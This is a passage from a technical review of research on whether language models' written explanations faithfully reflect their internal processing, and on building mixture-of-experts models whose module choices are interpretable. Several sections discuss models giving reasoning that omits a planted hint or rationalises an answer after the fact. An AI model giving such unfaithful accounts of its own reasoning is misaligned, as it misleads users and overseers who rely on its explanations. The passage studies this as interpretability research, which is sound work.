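In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing tests of whether a model's written explanations are faithful actually measure self-consistency. A typical test edits the input or the written reasoning and checks whether the model's outputs still fit together. But a faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, which these tests don't examine. A model could pass even if it produced its answers by one internal process and matching explanations by another. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

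The tests agreed little when run on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. The 1% is for reasoning written before the answer and the 65% is for explanations written after it, so the range slightly overstates the conflict. But results for reasoning written before the answer still ranged from 1% to 58%.

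GPT-2, a much weaker model, shows how such conflicts arise. It scored 100% on a test that plants a suggested answer and 0% on one that cuts the reasoning short, because it ignored both changes. A model passes the first test if it ignores the suggestion, but fails the second if it gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes closer to the model's processing. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two patterns, where 1 would mean they are identical. If two words contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 to the explanation, the similarity is about 0.47. On the sentence task, the averages for all 11 models were between −0.11 and 0.18. Parcalabescu and Frank say that this measure, too, measures self-consistency.

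One reply is that an explanation can fail such tests and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a planted hint may be incomplete rather than false. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned it, and attached this reasoning to the same question without the hint. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the plain question, c the model's normal reasoning, and c′ the reasoning written under the hint. The effect that passes through the reasoning is

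p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

In three small models given a hint from a supposed professor, this effect was clearly different from zero on every task. Some of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning, so the reasoning did more than justify a decision already made.

They also sampled 128 explanations per question to estimate how often a smaller batch would include at least one that mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint and batches of 16, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase with batch size as a sign that a single explanation is often too short to include everything. This part of the argument is weaker, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its explanations would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one explanation.

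Their distinction limits what the planted rule can show. In the invented example, the 270 reasons that omit the rule needn't be false. A reason such as "The question is about diabetes" could be true and could even have contributed to the choice. Zaman and Srivastava still consider hint tests a useful measure of whether models report a known influence. The company should therefore call its 10% a disclosure rate rather than a faithfulness score.

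Other researchers define faithfulness in terms of the model's behavior. Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) measures consistency between an explanation and the model's answers. These definitions suit users who mainly need to predict what a system will do, but they don't address Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, which concerns the process inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines that process more directly by intervening on the model's internal features and measuring the change in probability for each explanation. This method requires access to the model's weights.

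The objection is much weaker against the log check and the adapter swap, because neither depends on the model's account of what it did. A log has a correct answer that software can verify, and a swap changes part of the network itself.

### Checking the tests against known causes

A test of explanations should work on cases where the right explanation is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing what a model treats as fact. Suppose one version of a model is edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. For the first version, a good metric should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

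A metric's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the faithful explanation higher, and guessing gives 0.5. Across four tasks and two models, no metric reliably beat 0.5 in all eight comparisons. The most dependable one, which paraphrases the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, reliably beat 0.5 in five.

Some of the worst scores arise because pass-or-fail metrics often rate both explanations the same, and a tie counts as an error. When Zaman and Srivastava changed one such metric to a continuous score, its result on the fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.824. This is a reason for adapter tests to record changes in probability as well as changed answers. The edits were also unreliable on the analogy task, so failures there may not be caused by the metrics.

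Angdembay and colleagues found that one metric of faithfulness tends to rank explanations in the wrong order. The metric removes each step of a model's reasoning in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. On 633 examples labelled by human experts, the metric ranked a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only about 35% of the time (AUROC 0.349).

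One suggestion is that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, while a justification built around a fixed answer may fail without that step. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for reasoning that experts judged to be after-the-fact justification.

Human labels may be wrong here, since people can't see a model's internal process either. But the ranking also reversed in a separate set of cases where a hint had changed the answer. Those labels are imperfect too, because when the researchers sampled new answers without the hint, the model often reached the hinted answer anyway, and only 25% to 29% of the problems failed twice in a row.

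Planting a cause gives a test a known right answer, but a method that reveals one kind of cause may not reveal another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such "ground truth" is specific to particular tasks and constructions. A developer who shows that printed reasons disclose a planted rule about numbers would still have to test whether they disclose the effects of list order, praise in a description, and anything else that might influence the router.

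## Can a system be built so that its choice of module explains more?

Developers can try to make module names accurate from the start, instead of testing modules whose names may be inaccurate. They can train each module for a separate, named job or use modules simple enough for people to read. Researchers have tried both, with some success.

### Experts with assigned roles

Kim and colleagues studied networks that combine different kinds of input, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. One expert uses information found only in the poster, and another uses information found only in the summary. A third handles information found in both, and a fourth handles information that emerges only when the two are combined. Training teaches these roles by replacing one input with random noise. The poster expert's output should change when the poster is replaced, but not when the summary is.

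The network adds up the experts' outputs in its last step:

Σ wₑyₑ

Here yₑ is expert e's score for a genre, and wₑ is the router's weight for that expert. If the poster expert gives "horror" a score of 3 and has a weight of 0.4, it contributes exactly 1.2 to the total. Contributions are much harder to separate inside a language model, where each layer's output passes through further layers.

Kim and colleagues found that experts with different roles still encoded the inputs in overlapping ways. To push them apart, they tried adding one of three penalties to the training:

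- The cosine penalty discourages two experts from producing vectors that point in the same direction for the same input.
- The CKA penalty looks at a whole batch of inputs and discourages two experts from arranging them in the same pattern.
- The Barlow penalty discourages correlations between one number in an expert's vector and a different number in another expert's vector.

They tested the penalties on app screens (ENRICO), hospital records (MIMIC-IV) and films (MMIMDb), measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows how much better the highlighted features scored than random ones, so higher is better for both measures.

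| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, roles only | With a penalty | Sufficiency, roles only | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO | 13.2 | 22.4 to 29.1 | 8.8 | 16.2 to 23.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 3.3 | 5.3 to 8.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 to 8.4 |
| MMIMDb | 20.4 | 24.7 to 27.1 | 23.9 | 26.1 to 26.5 |

Every average rose, although some results varied widely across the three training runs. Where accuracy fell, it fell by less than two percentage points, partly because the researchers had ruled out penalties strong enough to lower it further.

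On ENRICO, assigning roles raised the comprehensiveness score only when combined with the CKA penalty. The score was 16.5 with neither, 13.2 with roles alone, 17.5 with the penalty alone, and 29.1 with both. The penalty also helped a standard mixture of experts with no assigned roles.

The researchers tested the roles on artificial data for which they knew which of four experts should matter. The CKA penalty raised the average weight on the correct expert from 16–31% to 27–42%, depending on the type of data. An even split would give each expert 25%. Most of the weight still went to experts whose roles didn't fit the data.

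### Experts trained on labelled examples

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave language models four experts named after functions of the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They made four copies of every layer in a trained model, and a router sends each token to one copy at each layer. The training had three stages:

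1. The researchers collected 3,055 problems with step-by-step solutions, most of them written by a language model. GPT-4o assigned each sentence of a solution to one of the four experts, and the tokens in that sentence trained only that expert.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without expert labels.

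The division of labor largely survived the third stage, although the labelled examples made up only about 0.3% of the data. The method therefore needed little labelled data, but the experts' names reflect GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as "logic" or "social".

The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Without the logic expert, the models did much worse on two mathematics tests. Removing the social expert slightly improved the scores on these tests, so losing just any expert doesn't cause the drop. This is good evidence that the name "logic" fits. Removing the language expert hurt performance on almost everything, which also fits its name, but a user can learn little about a particular answer from the label "language".

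The specialized models paid for this in accuracy on some tests. These are the results for the version based on Llama 3.2 3B, with all models trained on the same data:

| Test | Ordinary model | Four experts, no assigned jobs | Four named experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 48.6% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.1% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

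Naming the experts did not reduce performance compared with having four unnamed ones, and it helped in mathematics. But the model with named experts scored about three points lower on MMLU than an ordinary model, and it requires storing four copies of each layer.

The method also failed in a 3B model whose experts shared their attention mechanism, as they do in a standard mixture of experts, although a 1B model with the same design specialized as intended. AlKhamissi and colleagues haven't tested any model larger than 3B. Developers would have to repeat the removal tests before relying on the same labels in another model.

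### Experts trained on separate data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture of experts for organizations that can't share their data. Each organization trains one new expert on its own data alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. The shared frozen model keeps the experts compatible, so the developers can combine them without training them together.

The name of such an expert describes its data, and nothing else in the combined model trains directly on that data. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. An operator who loses the right to use a newspaper's archive could therefore remove the expert trained on it. Separately trained adapters have the same advantage.

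But knowing the data isn't the same as knowing the ability. Shi and colleagues also trained complete copies of the public model on one dataset each, which makes it possible to compare what the datasets teach:

| Test | Public model | Math data | Code data | News data | Academic data | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
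| Writing news | 76.0 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 77.7 | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

Each dataset was the best of these four for its own task. But the math data also improved programming about three quarters as much as the code data did. The news data added only 1.7 points to news writing, because the public model was already good at it.

With four datasets, FlexOlmo, whose experts are trained separately, averaged 47.8 over a range of tests. This was lower than the 51.5 reached by a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data together, which used about twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, joint training averaged 46.3.

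Shi and colleagues also tested a design close to Adaptive Minds, in which a language model reads each request and picks one of the single-dataset models to answer it. This design averaged 40.0 with one router and 40.8 with another. In mathematics, it scored 21.5 and 41.5 with the two routers, while the math model alone scored 50.4. Small adapters may lose less general ability than these fully retrained models, so choosing only one could lower scores less in Adaptive Minds. FlexOlmo avoids this loss by combining several experts for each token at each layer, but then there is no single expert to name as the choice.

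### What a removal test has to rule out

A removal test can make a module look more specialized than it is. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer and no assigned jobs. For each of six areas, they identified the 16 experts that the router most favored, recorded their predictions in advance, and blocked that group. They counted a group as a module only if blocking it did more damage in its own area than blocking 16 random experts, and if

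largest damage elsewhere ≤ ⅓ × damage in its own area

Only the Arabic group passed reliably. Blocking it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 8 equally likely tokens and choosing among 49. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts but was borderline on another, where blocking it also harmed Arabic. The mathematics group looked separate when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions. But blocking it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 points on general reasoning, though these tests were small.

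Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easier to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and general reasoning share computations. If so, "logic" will be harder to isolate than a language, and developers should test a logic module on several kinds of reasoning.

Experts may also be the wrong units to examine, because a model can have specialized parts even if they don't correspond to its experts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons tied to one domain, such as formal reasoning, harmed performance on tasks in that domain about ten times as much as on other tasks. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that removing the neurons that ranked highest for mathematics in six models lowered GSM8K scores from as high as 97% to about 1% or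 less. The models needed these neurons for mathematics, though they may also serve other purposes.

### Experts small enough to read

Another approach is to make each expert so simple that people can read what it does. In Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, an expert computes

u · f(v · h)

The model measures the hidden state h along the direction of the vector v, applies the fixed function f to the result, and adds that multiple of the vector u to the hidden state. The researchers could list the words that an expert promotes by comparing u with the model's vocabulary. One expert's list included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

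The router represents each token and each expert as a direction in a space of 64 dimensions, and selects the experts closest to the token. To steer the model toward an expert, the researchers moved the token's position p toward the expert's position c:

p′ = (p + λc) / ‖p + λc‖

where λ sets the strength. Steering toward a time-related expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. In one set of prompts, it rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Rewriting the vector u of a geographic expert cut the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones. These experiments support the labels much better than a list of words alone.

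Blocking a geographic expert also lowered the probability of geographic words, by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. That comparison is weak because the router selects only a few of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert would rarely be active. Blocking another active expert would be a better control.

Most experts were harder to label. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% of them to be clear specialists, and 65% had moderately mixed meanings. Steering worked about as well with a standard router, so the geometric design isn't needed to control experts, though it makes them easier to find. The models had at most 84 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

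An ordinary adapter would be difficult to read in the same way. A rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 16 × 7 × 32 = 3,584 pairs of directions, one to read from and one to write to. Even if someone could label each pair, the word "medical" would be a very rough summary of them.

### Tools that people can inspect

Knowing that a model used a calculator explains more than knowing it used a medical adapter, because anyone with the input can check the calculator's output. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to encourage models to choose such tools. Each tool has a penalty that reflects how unreliable and hard to troubleshoot it is. A calculator's penalty is 2, logistic regression's is 7, the neural network BERT's is 20, and a call to a large language model's is 30. The prompt tells the model to write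 several plans, add up the penalties in each, and carry out the lowest-penalty plan that doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

In one example, the model had to predict whether a conference would select a paper for an oral presentation. It used BERT without the cost list and, with the list, logistic regression, the kind of equation that Freedman and Toni fitted to models' choices. If an input counts how often a word appears, a weight of 0.7 means each additional appearance roughly doubles the odds of selection. A person can read the whole calculation, but the weights don't show why the conference prefers such papers.

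Across five models and 13 kinds of question, the method matched or improved cost in 61 of 65 cases and performance in 48 of them. Performance dropped slightly on questions of medium difficulty, where both readable and opaque tools could work. On the hardest questions, most models used opaque tools whether or not they were given the cost list. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

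The researchers set the costs using their own judgment and prompted the model to minimize them. A lower total shows that the model followed the instruction, but only a test with users could show whether people find the solutions easier to troubleshoot. Developers also have to supply a suitable tool for each task, which limits the method's flexibility.

### The module's computation and the router's reasons

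EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* team works, says that the model's four experts help users "to better understand how it comes to its answers". Suppose the model gets a mathematics problem wrong, and the record shows that the logic expert processed most of the tokens. The user can then rule out that the router caused the error by sending the problem to the social expert. But the logic expert is itself a large neural network, and the record would look the same whether it misread a number or multiplied incorrectly.

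The record also doesn't explain why the router chose an expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the social expert's probability correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. That supports calling it the social expert, but the ratings account for only about half of the variation in its probability, and the correlation doesn't identify which words caused a particular choice.

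FlexOlmo's router comes closer to a readable reason. Each expert i has a vector rᵢ, which starts as the average of vectors representing documents from its dataset and then changes during training. The router favors that expert over the public model when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r₀ · x

where x is the token's hidden state, r₀ is the public model's vector, and bᵢ is a constant that makes the expert harder to select. A developer can truthfully say that the news expert ran because the hidden state matched its vector well enough. To find out what in the request produced that match, the developer would still have to change the request and run the router again.

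In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model adds up the costs and picks a plan, so the stated reason, "this plan was the cheapest", may not be what caused the choice. Developers could fix this by having ordinary code calculate the costs and select the cheapest plan. The reason would then be true by design, but it wouldn't explain why the model had proposed those plans.
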